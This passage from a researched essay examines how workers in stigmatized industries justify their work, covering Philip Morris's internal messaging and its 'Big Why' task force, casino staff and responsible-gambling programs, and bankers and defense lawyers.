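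Managers also knew that the official tar and nicotine figures were misleading. The government measured tar and nicotine with a machine that smoked cigarettes in a standard way. Alix Freedman reported in The Wall Street Journal that a 1974 Philip Morris document acknowledged that people generally took in more than the machine predicted, especially from low-tar brands. The document recommended keeping the test because "It gives low ratings." Philip Morris spokesman Steve Parrish defended the test as a way to compare brands.

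According to McDaniel and Malone's *What Is Our Story?* (2015), Philip Morris's 1979 employee manual had a section called "Smoking and Health—The Open Question", which argued that statistical associations could not establish that smoking caused disease. An association alone does not prove a cause, but scientists had much more evidence than that by 1979.

A machine operator who told his brother-in-law that the experts still disagreed was denying the injury in words his employer had written for him. He could easily have believed them, but he also had some reason to question them, because the packs he handled all day carried a government health warning.

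The companies had a legal reason to keep open the question of whether smoking was addictive. In a memo quoted in *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction*, someone at the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying group, called the claim of addiction "the most potent weapon a prosecuting attorney can have". The writer saw that the companies could not defend smoking as a free choice if the smoker was addicted.

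### Justifications under oath

In 1993, the Miami lawyer Stanley Rosenblatt questioned several tobacco executives under oath on behalf of flight attendants who said secondhand smoke had harmed them at work. In excerpts published by the Roanoke Times (1993), Rosenblatt asked William Campbell, the president of Philip Morris's American cigarette company, whether his conscience was clear. "I think that I sell a legal product in a legal way," Campbell replied. He added that the public knew about the risks from the warnings, and that anyone who really wanted to quit could.

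Rosenblatt then asked what Campbell would tell his own child. Campbell said a 16-year-old was too young to decide about smoking. If she asked again at 22, he would want to know whether she had all the information she needed, but it would be "her adult decision in the end".

Martin Orlowsky, an executive at the rival company Lorillard, thought cigarettes were not addictive because he had quit when he decided to and had decided to start again four years later. Michael Rosenbaum, whose company owned the cigarette maker Liggett, said he was not a doctor and did not know whether smoking caused cancer. He burst into tears after Rosenblatt compared people who denied that link with people who denied the Holocaust. The comparison was cruel enough that he could have cried without feeling guilty about cigarettes.

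The executives often used identical words, and their lawyers sat beside them, so the testimony is a poor guide to what they privately believed. But Campbell smoked about ten cigarettes a day and Orlowsky smoked a pack. Both men may have thought the risk was small, or found it harder to quit than they said.

Adult choice is the best of these defenses, because people are entitled to take risks for pleasure. It is much weaker for cigarettes than for mountaineering. Most American smokers start before 18, when by Campbell's own standard they are too young to decide. The 1974 document shows the company wanted to keep figures it knew understated what smokers inhaled. The Tobacco Institute memo shows that people in the industry knew the argument would fail if smokers were addicted.

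In April 1994, Campbell and six other chief executives told a congressional subcommittee that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. Many Americans who watched the hearing thought the executives were lying, according to the Washington Post Magazine (1999). The Seattle Times' *Tobacco Executives Swear Cigarettes Are Not Deadly* (1997) reports that a month after Liggett admitted that smoking could cause cancer, four top executives, including the president of Philip Morris, still swore that it could not kill.

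By October 1997, Philip Morris was conceding that smoking was addictive "under some definitions". Parrish, by then its senior vice president for corporate affairs, went further in an interview for PBS Frontline's *Steve Parrish* and said he personally believed nicotine was addictive. He defended the industry by arguing that hundreds of thousands of people depended on it for their livelihood, and that if lawsuits bankrupted it, "there will just be new manufacturers", or perhaps a black market.

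This applies the replaceability argument to a whole industry. It is fairly convincing as an argument against bankruptcy, since smokers would still want cigarettes, but it doesn't work against taxes or advertising limits, which reduce the number of people who want to smoke.

### The plan to leave tobacco

A few years before these depositions, some of Philip Morris's leaders considered getting out of the cigarette business. In 1990, the vice chairman, R. W. Murray, wrote that tobacco could be a dying industry and that the company's future lay mainly in food. Philip Morris had bought the food company Kraft two years earlier. Murray proposed that the company first try to improve the climate for tobacco, and sell the cigarette business if that had not worked after two years.

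He was also worried about morale. After the Kraft purchase, one employee asked whether the company really wanted its food customers to know that a cigarette maker owned it. Murray answered that none of the businesses had any reason to be ashamed of the others. At a 1991 meeting, image consultants compared the tobacco business to prostitution and drug trafficking. Two years later, outside board members noticed poor morale at the American cigarette company, though it was still extremely profitable.

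In 1994, senior management backed a plan to separate the food and tobacco businesses. On lawyers' advice, the company dropped the plan a month after announcing it. Michael Miles, the chief executive, who had come from Kraft, stepped down soon afterwards, and Murray and Geoffrey Bible, both tobacco veterans, took over.

The managers' reasons for a split were largely commercial. They worried about lawsuits, a boycott of Kraft products, and investors who valued the food business less because a tobacco company owned it. A split would have helped employees in the food business without changing anything for smokers.

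Selling the cigarette business might have made little difference to smokers at first either, because a rival would gladly have bought Marlboro. It could have mattered more in the long run, because politicians would have seen the country's biggest cigarette company give up a profitable business it considered indefensible, and the industry would have lost its most powerful lobbyist.

### A new story for the staff

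In the mid-1990s, Philip Morris executives talked to employees mainly about market share and courtroom victories. Chief executive Geoffrey Bible's motto was "If you're right, and you fight, you win!" Philip Morris later decided to improve its image. *What Is Our Story?* uses 200 company documents, mostly from 1999 to 2002, to trace how the company presented the change to its staff.

The company surveyed its American cigarette employees in 1998, and they apparently thought better of the company than of its senior management. On a five-point scale, they gave the company 3.8 for social responsibility and 3.4 for honesty, but the statement that people could believe what senior management told them scored only 2.8. Morale scored 2.3. Senior management counted 3.8 or more as a strength and 3.2 or less as a weakness.

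In 1999, Philip Morris launched a program called "Philip Morris in the 21st Century". *Soda and Tobacco Industry Corporate Social Responsibility Campaigns* quotes a confidential description of the program that lists improving attitudes toward "the company and the people who work for it" as one of its aims. The company's new story described employees as parents, neighbors, friends and involved citizens, and listed its gifts to causes such as the arts, job training and disaster relief. The standard version did not mention cigarettes. Workers in other stigmatized jobs turn their own attention to the pleasant parts of their work, but at Philip Morris the corporate affairs department did this for employees through speeches, newsletters, company television and orientation sessions.

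In 2000, after decades of telling its staff otherwise, Philip Morris acknowledged that smoking caused disease and was addictive. Corporate Affairs explained the reversal to employees by saying that the company's views had evolved. It said the company used to focus on the little that scientists did not know, but now accepted that they knew enough. McDaniel and Malone call this account patently false, because the company had recognized for 50 years that smoking caused disease and death.

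Executives also told employees that the company had fallen "out of step" with society and developed a "bunker mentality". That is close to what Ashforth and Kreiner predicted for morally tainted work, where they expected a strong sense of "us" and "them" and little patience for critics. Tobacco fits that prediction better than the Swedish arms company did. But Philip Morris executives had denied having a bunker mentality in 1991 and 1996, and by 1999 they had a motive to admit it because defensiveness is a milder fault than lying.

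Philip Morris called its new policy "societal alignment", which meant finding out what people expected of a responsible tobacco company and responding to it. Focus groups in and around Chicago, New York and Boston wanted such a company to admit the dangers of smoking, discourage young people from smoking, make amends and develop less harmful products. Executives also planned to influence those expectations. In a 2004 survey, 59% of respondents thought phasing out cigarettes would be the responsible thing for cigarette companies to do, but Philip Morris did not do so.

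### How employees reacted

Many employees were unconvinced. In one internal survey, only 3% of corporate affairs staff thought colleagues in other departments understood the need for societal alignment very well. Parrish expected some employees to see the policy as a surrender to the company's enemies and others to assume the good old days would soon return.

In 2003, Philip Morris showed employee focus groups a television advertisement explaining that light cigarettes were no safer than regular ones. Most of the employees, who had spent years learning to defend the product, disliked it. One asked, "Why are you trying to get rid of our customers?" They preferred a more positive message that presented smoking as a choice.

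The company even helped some smokers quit. It paid for programs for young smokers and created an online program called QuitAssist (McDaniel, Lown and Malone, 2017, *It doesn’t seem to make sense for a company that sells cigarettes*).

Consultants who interviewed 25 senior employees in 2002 heard that some workers worried the company would go out of business if efforts to prevent youth smoking succeeded. Their worry reflected the company's reliance on young smokers as future customers more realistically than the official story did.

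Other employees took the new story more seriously than their managers did. The youth smoking prevention department offered $250 and a plaque for any idea it used. It received between 180 and 240 ideas from 1999 to 2002 and rewarded three of them: sponsoring a television documentary about raising resilient children, advertising a school curriculum in an education newspaper, and sending materials to religious organizations. It turned down proposals to support a national minimum smoking age of 21 and to fine shops that sold cigarettes to minors.

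McDaniel and Malone could not find out why the department rejected most of the ideas. Some were plainly bad, such as publishing the names of children who had lost a scholarship because they smoked. But none of the three winning ideas would have made cigarettes harder to buy. Congress raised the minimum age for buying them to 21 in 2019, and by then the company supported the change.

### The search for a purpose

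While employees were learning the new story, a task force of 23 executives and consultants at Philip Morris USA was trying to work out what the company was for. McDaniel and Malone's *The Big WHY* (2012) describes the group's work, using 150 documents from 2000 to 2002. Mike Szymanczyk, the chief executive, backed the task force and asked it how the company could "deliver social value on a large scale". The members called the problem "The Big Why", and several times they asked, "Why do we exist?"

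They could not find a good answer. A senior manager observed that the product had no perceived social value except to the smoker. The task force considered pleasure, but one member said something about the word "gives me pause". Members also discussed apologizing for the past, but thought an apology would seem insincere unless the company also changed its practices. The idea disappeared from their papers before the final recommendations, which gave priority to secondhand smoke, cigarette litter and the management of suppliers.

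The task force's statement of principles went through many drafts in 2001, and senior managers reviewed it repeatedly.

| Draft | Social value | Marketing |
|---|---|---|
| April 2 | Create social value as well as economic value | Keep marketing appropriate to the health risks and barely visible to minors |
| May 21 | Provide both kinds of value to the shareholder, and benefit future generations | Avoid appealing to nonsmokers, and encourage smokers who want to quit |
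| June 6 | Provide both kinds of value to society, with an acceptable return to the shareholder | Neither advocate smoking nor discourage quitting |
| November 11 | Provide returns to the shareholder | Market responsibly to adults who choose to smoke |

All employees received the November version. It no longer promised to benefit future generations; that promise was dropped after discussions with senior managers and some employees.

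The task force also decided what to tell staff about its work. Some members feared that the task force's existence implied the company had been irresponsible, so they collected examples of good behavior, such as arts sponsorship and benefits for domestic partners. The summary for employees emphasized this history. One employee asked how the company could change public opinion of its practices if it concluded that it was already responsible.

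Szymanczyk's question seems to have been sincere, at least at first, since a public relations exercise would hardly have needed nine months of uncomfortable meetings. McDaniel and Malone infer from the failure that there may be no real argument for the industry in its present form. Smokers' pleasure should probably count for something, but executives were reluctant to make that case even though they had every incentive to.

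### Philip Morris becomes Altria

In November 2001, the same month as the final draft, Philip Morris announced that it would rename its parent company Altria. Smith, Offen and Malone found in its internal papers that the change came out of a struggle over the company's image that went back to about 1990. The new name took effect in January 2003. In *Philip Morris is Changing Its Name, But Not Its Harmful Practices* (2003), the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids dismissed the change as a public relations gesture that would not save a single life.

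The name change probably helped some employees more than others. A Kraft employee could now say that her parent company was Altria, and most strangers would not react, but the people who made Marlboros still worked for Philip Morris USA. The new name was supposed to loosen the company's association with cigarettes, but Altria separated from Kraft in 2007 and became mainly a cigarette company.

### The 2006 ruling

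In 2006, a federal judge ruled in *United States v. Philip Morris* that Philip Morris and other tobacco companies had deceived the public about the link between smoking and disease. She ordered them to publish corrections, and they fought the order in court for more than a decade. The ruling made it much harder to describe the industry's earlier position as an honest scientific disagreement.

It did not establish that every employee who repeated the company's position was lying. A sales representative who had relied on the 1979 manual was closer to a victim of the deception. In testimony published by the U.S. Department of Justice, an expert on decision-making who was asked to assume the companies were guilty argued that misconduct would continue unless the court changed their managers' incentives and biases. On that view, replacing a few dishonest executives would not have been enough.

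### The smoke-free answer

Philip Morris International, which sells Marlboro outside the United States, separated from Altria in 2008. It now answers the Big Why by saying that it wants to replace cigarettes with products that don't burn tobacco, such as nicotine pouches and devices that heat tobacco. Its employees can say that they are helping smokers give up the most dangerous way of taking nicotine.

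This may be true, because burning tobacco produces most of the harmful chemicals in smoke, and many smokers who fail to quit could still switch. *Is low-nicotine Marlboro snus really snus?* (2008) accepted evidence that Swedish snus, a moist tobacco placed under the lip, is less harmful than cigarettes, though not harmless. In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration authorized the sale of the company's Zyn nicotine pouches, partly because they contain far smaller amounts of harmful substances than cigarettes.

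But a safer product does not guarantee a healthier population. Some smokers will use pouches where they can't smoke and keep smoking elsewhere, and some young people who would never have smoked will start using nicotine. The snus paper also questioned whether Philip Morris's American version should be called snus. A substitute with too little nicotine to satisfy smokers may promote the cigarette brand printed on the tin more than it improves their health.

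Critics also distrust the company's motives. *Heated tobacco products* describes a confidential 2014 plan by Philip Morris International to become a "trusted and indispensable partner" and get governments to accept harm reduction as legitimate policy. The plan shows that the company expected political benefits from the new products, but they could still be safer. *Identifying misleading corporate narratives* objected that the company talked of transformation while earning more than 80% of its revenue from cigarettes and other products that burn. That share has since fallen considerably.

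The more serious objection is that a company can use its improved reputation to resist regulation. *Association between tobacco company corporate social responsibility claims, support for the company*, a February 2026 study of Brazilians' attitudes, cites evidence that Philip Morris International and British American Tobacco have used responsibility campaigns to block, weaken and delay tobacco control.

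An engineer who designs a device that smokers switch to completely has a good defense of her work. That defense is less useful to a colleague who markets Marlboro, unless the company would really give up Marlboro sales. One test of this is whether the company supports measures that help people quit nicotine altogether, since it earns nothing from people who have quit.

### Whose views the archive preserves

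Unlike interviews, the archive preserves what people wrote and then deleted. Philip Morris executives interviewed in late 2001 would have talked about responsible marketing and returns to shareholders. The drafts show that the same executives had considered more demanding promises, and roughly when they abandoned them. Interviews with weapons designers can't provide a similar record, because a designer may have forgotten an argument he gave up or prefer not to mention it.

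But lawyers influenced what went into the files. An assistant general counsel sat on the task force and reviewed all its documents. Reason quotes a leaked Brown & Williamson letter warning that certain evidence could help plaintiffs win punitive damages, so anyone who followed such advice would have been careful about what they wrote. After 1998, everyone at Philip Morris knew that outsiders might one day read their papers. Companies may also have destroyed or concealed some documents, and others never came up in a lawsuit.

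The meeting notes rarely record who argued for what, and researchers cannot ask the speakers what they meant. McDaniel and Malone also openly want to end the industry in its present form. This may affect which documents they emphasize, although anyone can look up the originals.

Ordinary employees' own views are the hardest to find in the documents, and most of the evidence of factory workers' doubts comes from senior staff who described them to consultants. The suggestion scheme is an exception, because lower-level employees could submit their own ideas. One idea for preventing youth smoking was to stop making cigarettes and close the company's plants. The department rejected it, and McDaniel and Malone's account doesn't show whether it was a protest, a joke or a serious attempt to win the $250.

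## What do responsible-gambling programs do for people who work in gambling?

Unlike cigarette factory workers, who rarely see a customer fall ill, slot-machine attendants may watch the same man lose his wages every Friday. Many casinos and clubs give attendants a way to respond through "responsible-gambling" programs, which are meant to stop customers from gambling more than they can afford.

Critics of gambling may also be easier to satisfy than critics of tobacco. In a survey for the Connecticut Department of Mental Health and Addiction Services (2024), 67.2% of adults thought the harm of gambling outweighed the benefits, but 63.4% did not think gambling was morally wrong. Many respondents seem to object to what gambling does to some customers rather than to the industry's existence, so a casino that stopped harming those customers would meet their objection.

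### What the programs contain

Most programs train staff to recognize the signs of problem gambling and have them refer anyone who asks for help to a counseling service. They let customers who want to stop sign up for self-exclusion, which asks the venue to keep them out, and let customers who want to cut down set a spending limit. They also use signs and on-screen messages to explain the odds or suggest a break.

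Few of these measures began with good evidence. In *Responsible Gambling*, Blaszczynski, Collins and colleagues (2011) tried to agree on the minimum a program should contain, and admitted that many existing programs relied on general impressions because data were lacking.

The best-known framework for responsible-gambling programs is the "Reno model," which Blaszczynski, Ladouceur and Shaffer (2004) set out in *A science-based framework for responsible gambling*. It divides responsibility among the player, the industry and the state. The player decides whether to gamble and how much to spend. The industry gives players the information they need to choose and avoids exploiting them, and the state makes consumer protection laws. Shaffer, Ladouceur and colleagues (2016) applied the same principles to treating patients in *Extending the RENO Model*.

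Hancock and Smith (2017), in *Critiquing the Reno Model I-IV International Influence on Regulators and Governments (2004–2015)*, object that the model makes individuals responsible for harm and gives governments an excuse for weak regulation. Public-health researchers, including Wardle, Degenhardt and colleagues in *The Lancet Public Health Commission on gambling*, focus more on the industry and its products. To them, telling gamblers to be careful is a bit like telling motorists to be careful on a road with no speed limit. The model's defenders reply that critics have misunderstood its idea of individual responsibility, and that the model is only one of many possible public-health strategies. The public seems to fall in between, since 70.8% of the Connecticut respondents thought gamblers and providers shared responsibility for reducing harm.

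A cashier who accepts the Reno model can say that the club gave the customer a leaflet and the customer made his own choice. This is reframing, because it denies responsibility. If the public-health critics are right, the machine's design and the club's opening hours also influenced that choice, and the gambling industry controls both.

*The Moral Economy of Casino Work in Singapore* (2020) describes employees who valued personal detachment as professionalism and believed strongly in self-responsibility. Vanessa, a 27-year-old guest service representative from the Philippines, wondered whether she and her colleagues were going to hell. She decided it was fine "as long as you are doing your job in the casino". She was supporting two young children at home and hoped the job would let her bring them to Singapore.

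### Is it refocusing?

Responsible-gambling programs look like refocusing because they let people in the industry talk about caring for customers instead of about the money that heavy losers bring in. They can also support reframing ("we protect people") or recalibrating ("gambling harms only a few").

Companies have an obvious reason to publicize their responsible-gambling programs. Leung and Snell (2021) used theories of impression management to analyze eight years of annual and social-responsibility reports from the American and Macau branches of four gambling multinationals. These reports are good evidence of what a company wants outsiders to notice, but casino dealers may never read them.

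Refocusing fits an executive's use of the program better than a floor worker's. An attendant who has taken the course can recognize harm she might otherwise have missed. If she can act on it, looking after customers is a real part of her job, but otherwise the program makes the worst part of the job harder to ignore.

### Few people, but much of the money

The recalibrating claim is the easiest to check. SBC News (2026) reports that 2.4% of adults in Britain's official 2025 survey had a score that counts as problem gambling, down from 2.7% in 2024. Problem gamblers are a small minority, but Gambling Commission figures show a rate of 4.5% in the most deprived parts of England, compared with 1.2% in the least deprived.

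But these people provide a share of the industry's revenue far out of proportion to their numbers. The estimates below come from the Connecticut study and the Massachusetts Gaming Commission's *Social and Economic Impacts of Casino Introduction to Massachusetts* (2024), except the Massachusetts population figure, which comes from New Hampshire Public Radio's *Most casino revenue in Massachusetts comes from problem gamblers* (2024). "At-risk" gamblers show some warning signs but don't meet the threshold for problem gambling.

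| Type of gambling | Group | Share of the population | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut lottery | Problem gamblers | 1.8% | 12.4% |
| Connecticut sports betting | Problem gamblers | 1.8% | 51.0% |
| All legal gambling in Connecticut | Problem gamblers | 1.8% | 21.5% |
| All legal gambling in Connecticut | Problem and at-risk gamblers | 6.7% | 70.6% |
| Massachusetts casinos | Problem and at-risk gamblers | 9.9% | 90% |

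The Massachusetts headline is overstated, because the 90% includes at-risk gamblers, some of whom may never come to serious harm. In Connecticut, at-risk gamblers provided about 49% of revenue, more than twice as much as problem gamblers did. The Massachusetts trend is still worrying, because the share rose from 74% to 90% in the ten years since the study began, while the proportion of residents who are at-risk or problem gamblers did not change.

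Other estimates vary widely. *Gambling consumption and harm* (Kesaite, Wardle and Rossow, 2023) reviewed six studies of how concentrated gambling is, all of which found that people with gambling problems spent a disproportionate amount. In one, problem gamblers were 2.8% of the sample and accounted for 18.8% of spending. In another, based on online players' account records, their share was over 70% for online casino games. The studies used different measures, so their results cannot be averaged. The World Health Organization's *Gambling* (2024) estimates that people who gamble at harmful levels account for around 60% of losses worldwide.

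Heavy spending does not prove harm. In the first of those studies, only 29% of the biggest spenders were problem gamblers, and some of the rest could presumably afford what they spent. *New Study* (Rose, 2026) reports that the top 20% of American online casino players account for 95% of the money bet, but that alone doesn't show how many of them are harmed.

A dealer who says that gambling harms only a few customers is right about the number but may give a misleading picture of the business. The median Connecticut gambler spent $413 in a year, while the average was $4,047, because a small number of people spent so much. Her wages depend far more on those heavy spenders than on occasional customers.

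### What staff do when they see a problem

In New South Wales, Australia, everyone whose job involves gaming machines must take an accredited course. For *Responsible Conduct of Gambling Study*, Hing, Russell and Rawat (2020) surveyed 2,298 employees, managers and directors of clubs and hotels there and held focus groups with 20 of them.

Over 90% of respondents said their venue had a self-exclusion scheme, and about 80% said it had procedures for customers who asked for help. But customers rarely asked. Respondents heard from an average of 2.2 a year, and most heard from none.

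Staff saw many more people who seemed to need help than they approached. About 21% of respondents saw customers with signs of problem gambling most of the time or always, and another 63% sometimes did. Over the previous year, respondents had approached an average of 1.1 of these customers each, and most had not approached any.

In the focus groups, staff said they had been trained not to approach customers who hadn't asked for help, and several thought doing so was illegal. They were supposed to tell a supervisor instead, but supervisors were often busy or elsewhere, and staff seldom heard what happened next. Many described "unwritten pressure" to keep people gambling and leave high rollers alone. About 10% of survey respondents knew of illegal practices at their venue, such as offering free or discounted alcohol to encourage gambling.

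Some of their caution was reasonable. Staff worried about insulting a customer, misjudging him or making him violent. In one study that tested their judgment, venue staff identified only 36% of customers with gambling problems, although staff in other studies felt confident they could spot them.

The New South Wales participants were volunteers, so people unhappy with the programs may have been more likely to join a focus group, but survey respondents had some reason to make their venues look good. Research elsewhere supports the main finding. *Assisting problem gamblers in the gaming venue*, based on interviews with 48 staff in Queensland, concluded that venues would probably keep ignoring the vast majority of problem gamblers as long as they relied on staff discretion.

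Casino workers in Macau describe similar difficulties in *Gaming staff face challenges over ending problematic gaming behavior*, a Macau Daily Times report on interviews with 49 frontline employees of six casino companies. The employees could generally recognize problem gamblers but rarely stepped in, partly because they did not know whether it was their job. The interviewers also noted that Macau directed most of its responsible-gambling campaigns at residents, though visitors from mainland China provide most of the revenue.

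Managers can improve matters. The Australian focus groups knew of clubs that had hired a responsible-gambling manager or a chaplain, or had a system for checking on customers' welfare. A few venues had reportedly paid more attention to harm after they began to rely less on gaming machines, possibly because addressing it then cost them less money.

### Dealers who want out

Most of what researchers know about how casino staff feel comes from Macau. For *The lived experience of frontline casino workers*, Manian, Yan and Zeng (2024) interviewed 46 people about long-term exposure to gambling. Some felt indifferent to what they saw, while others felt sympathy, confusion or worry. The interviewees also talked about malpractice by their employers and the damage gambling does to society, which the researchers grouped as "dirty work".

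In *Defining who you are not*, Lai, Chan and Lam (2013) asked 152 casino dealers how morally dirty they thought their work was, whether they wanted to quit, and how far they "disidentified" with their occupation and their employer. A dealer who disidentifies with her occupation takes some of her self-respect from being unlike other dealers, which goes beyond feeling no attachment to the job.

Dealers who thought the work was dirtier disidentified more with both the occupation and the casino, and those who disidentified more were more inclined to quit. Dealers who disidentified with the occupation were less inclined to leave if it gave them more status, and those who disidentified with the casino were less inclined to leave if they felt it supported them. The causation might partly run the other way, since someone who has decided to leave may start to see the job as dirtier.

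Ashforth and Kreiner expected moral taint to draw workers together, but the dealers who felt it most were the ones who pulled away. Dealers who had found a convincing defense of the job may have stopped thinking of it as dirty, so the expectation and the finding could each be true of different people.

All three researchers later worked on *Changing Experiences of Work Dirtiness, Occupational Disidentification, and Employee Withdrawal* (Schaubroeck, Lam and colleagues, 2018), which followed employees for six weeks and compared each person with themselves from week to week. When people experienced their work as dirtier than usual, they disidentified more with the occupation, which in turn made them more withdrawn at work and more inclined to change jobs. The link between dirtiness and disidentification was weaker under leaders who emphasized the team.

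The study compared each person with themselves over time, so a generally gloomy temperament cannot explain the pattern. The results also suggest that taint varies with what happened at work that week. If so, a program that let a dealer help a customer might do more for her than a general assurance that the company cares. It might equally harm her by showing her several customers she wasn't allowed to help.

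### The people who design the machines

Slot-machine designers rarely have to face a customer who has lost everything. For *Addiction by Design* (2012), Natasha Dow Schüll interviewed gamblers and designers during fifteen years of field research in Las Vegas. Many gamblers cared less about winning than about staying in what they called the "machine zone", a trance in which daily worries disappeared.

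The designers aimed to increase "time on device", and they could say they were giving players what they wanted, which was often true even of players who were ruining themselves. The same thinking influenced casino buildings. Schüll explains that many avoid right-angled corners because a sharp turn makes people stop and think about what they are doing.

Designers could also concentrate on the craft and the competition, much as Livermore's physicists concentrated on the next test. The director of responsible gaming at IGT, a large slot-machine maker, once said that the company's game designers thought about beating their competitors and didn't even think about addiction. Her department may have made this easier, because everyone else could leave worrying about addiction to its specialists. Safety teams at AI labs may create the same risk.

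A gambling-machine designer can probably protect more gamblers than an attendant who hands out leaflets. Hing and colleagues recommended trials of machines with a maximum bet of one Australian dollar and no jackpots or bonus features. They also wanted to remove the celebratory sounds that play when someone bets a dollar and gets fifty cents back. A designer who made these changes could defend her work much better than a colleague who pointed to the helpline number on the machine.

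### Do the programs reduce harm?

The evidence is discouraging for programs that mainly inform people and wait for them to ask for help. Rates of problem gambling in New South Wales had not changed, so Hing and colleagues concluded that this approach was having little effect there. That isn't conclusive, since the rates might have risen without the programs. But Hing and colleagues also cite a survey in which 22% of people who had excluded themselves tried to get back in, and 92% of those succeeded. Staff said they were expected to recognize too many people from very poor photographs.

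Measures that don't depend on the gambler's willpower or the attendant's courage look more promising. The Connecticut researchers called the state's existing services a good model for the country but still recommended mandatory spending limits, which they said work much better than voluntary ones. Kesaite and colleagues describe a study which found that Norwegian adolescents gambled less often, and fewer had gambling problems, after the country banned gaming machines from accepting banknotes. Experts writing for the Council of Europe say the effectiveness of the available measures for online gambling needs further study.

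Governments have recently begun to rely less on gambling companies' good intentions. In April 2025, Britain limited bets on online slot machines to £5 a spin, and in May to £2 for people under 25. It also introduced a compulsory levy on gambling companies. Track360's *Responsible Gambling Statistics 2026* (2026) gives the rate for online companies as 1.1% of what they keep after paying out winnings, with half of the money going to treatment, 30% to prevention and 20% to research. The Point (2026) reports that Australia passed a law in August 2026 to restrict advertising for online gambling, after the country's annual gambling losses reached a record.

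An employee of a British betting company can now truthfully say that her industry pays for treatment. But the company pays the levy at the same rate whether the money came from a contented hobbyist or someone who has remortgaged his house, so the levy gives it no particular reason to protect the second customer. The limit on bets, by contrast, restricts how fast that customer can lose money.

It is too early to tell whether the British changes have worked. Problem gambling fell by 0.3 percentage points in 2025, but the "moderate-risk" group, the next level down in severity, grew from 3.1% to 3.5% of adults. The two groups together went from 5.8% to 5.9%, so some people may have moved from problem gambling to moderate risk.

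### Following the money

A responsible-gambling program that works should reduce a casino's revenue. If problem gamblers provide 21.5% of revenue, as in Connecticut, and a program halves what they spend, revenue should fall by about 11%. Sports betting revenue should fall by about a quarter. New customers could make up the difference, so total revenue is only a rough measure of whether the program works. A company could provide much better evidence by publishing how much it earns from its heaviest losers each year and letting outside researchers check whether those people are in trouble.

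Employees can look for similar evidence at their own venue. An attendant could ask how many customers the venue persuaded to stop gambling in the past month, how much those customers had been spending, and what happened to the last colleague who interrupted a high roller. If nobody can name a customer the venue has lost because of the program, the program probably eases the staff's consciences more than it helps gamblers.

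For a single venue, a well-meaning manager may well be right that a gambler she turns away will only go to the casino next door. This replaceability argument doesn't apply to binding limits that follow a gambler from one venue to the next, which Hing and colleagues wanted for all of New South Wales. Such limits would also protect a careful club from losing customers to a careless one, so a manager who believes the argument has a good reason to support the limits.

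## Do prestige and high pay protect workers from moral taint?

Researchers call the protection that a prestigious job gives its holder a "status shield". Soral and colleagues give the example of a physician, who does not feel threatened even by a strong stigma. Disaffected casino dealers in Macau were less inclined to quit if the job gave them status, and status should have a much stronger effect for a surgeon or an investment banker.

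They credit the term to a 1989 paper by Barbara Stenross and Sherryl Kleinman, who studied police detectives. The sociologist Arlie Hochschild had already used it in 1983 for a narrower kind of protection. People are less likely to take their anger out on someone of high status, so a furious airline passenger is more likely to shout at a flight attendant than at the pilot. A worker with this protection hears fewer complaints, even if people think no better of her work.

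### Better arguments or more blame?

Prestige and high pay could protect workers in several ways. Education gives workers practice in arguing, and a professional code gives them an established principle to cite. A high income suggests that somebody values the work, and powerful clients may admire work that other people condemn. Prestigious workers also get a better hearing. A newspaper may print an article by a bank's chief executive, but it seldom asks a debt collector for one. However, respectful audiences can accept weak arguments, so their approval is poor evidence that the work is harmless.

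The same advantages could attract blame. A janitor at a cigarette factory may have taken the only steady job in town, but critics can reasonably ask a lawyer with five job offers why she chose the cigarette company.

People also blame workers in low-prestige jobs for their choices. Ashforth and Kreiner argue that as people have gained more choice of occupation, outsiders often assume that nobody would do low-prestige dirty work unless they had left themselves no better option. Outsiders may therefore suspect a janitor of failure and a lawyer of greed. Only the suspicion of greed is moral, so prestige could spare the lawyer contempt and still leave her with more moral blame than the janitor.

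### Bankers after 2008

The financial crisis was a severe test of whether prestige and high pay protect workers from moral taint. Investment bankers had elite educations, high pay and some of the world's largest companies as clients. They could also justify their work with a respectable theory that a company's only proper purpose is to enrich its shareholders. Bonuses supposedly served that purpose by rewarding people for the revenue they brought in.

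Then the American government had to buy $250 billion of shares in the banks. In December 2008, the Associated Press reported that banks receiving bailouts had given their top executives $1.6 billion in bonuses, stock options and other benefits.

For *What Good is Wall Street?* (2015), Roulet analyzed 58 opinion articles about finance from three major American newspapers between 2007 and 2011. The writers attacked bankers for nearly every advantage that might have protected them from stigma. They mocked young bankers as fresh out of business school. One asked whether Wall Street's work was three times as valuable to society as that of other well-paid occupations. They called the industry's lobbying "legalized bribery", and one proposed that members of Congress wear the logos of the banks that funded them, like racing drivers.

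The columnists took the bankers' arguments seriously enough to answer them, but didn't accept them. One replied to the case for bonuses by pointing out that they rewarded success without punishing failure, which encouraged bankers to hide the risk of rare disasters. Few debt collectors see anyone analyze their reasoning so closely.

Status also affected who could escape the blame. Some writers attacked "Wall Street" with arguments about investment banks, then extended the blame to the rest of finance. Robert Wilmers, the chief executive of M&T Bank, worked hard to distinguish his bank from the "bad banks", while a cashier at a local branch could make that distinction mainly to her friends.

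Roulet's sample consists mostly of New York Times articles, and he was looking for attacks, so the sample cannot show how many Americans agreed or how bankers felt. He also contradicts himself about the cause of the stigma, calling a clash between an industry's values and society's sufficient but not necessary in some places and necessary but not sufficient in another. Criticism of a single industry can't establish either claim.

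Bankers faced similar hostility in Britain. In her thesis *Scumbag Millionaires*, named after a tabloid insult, Stanley (2012) studied how people used language to build and resist the stigma. She, Kate Mackenzie Davey and Gillian Symon later examined how the British media portrayed investment banking as dirty work.

Prestige and high pay evidently did not stop the press from casting bankers as dirty workers, but they may have made the label easier to bear. Roulet's earlier research found that corporate clients kept hiring the most heavily criticized banks, so a banker could keep his clients' good opinion even after losing that of newspaper readers. The job also remained attractive. *Entering finance*, written more than a decade after the crisis, describes a finance career as promising prestige and wealth while carrying a stigma.

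### Defense lawyers and doctors

Unlike the bankers, criminal defense lawyers have a public reason for serving people whom almost everyone dislikes. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, representing a client does not mean endorsing the client's views or activities. The rules also allow a defense lawyer to make the prosecution prove every element of its case, but forbid her to offer evidence she knows is false. In England and Wales, the "cab-rank rule" generally requires barristers to take any suitable case in their field, whatever they think of the client.

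When a criminal defense lawyer says she is only doing her job, she is denying responsibility, much as a debt collector does when he blames the bank. Her claim is more convincing because courts make mistakes, and nobody can reliably tell in advance which defendants are innocent. A prosecutor also opposes her, and a judge can stop her if she breaks the rules. A lawyer who privately advises a cigarette company on what to put in its memos has no opponent, so she can't fully rely on the defense lawyer's justification.

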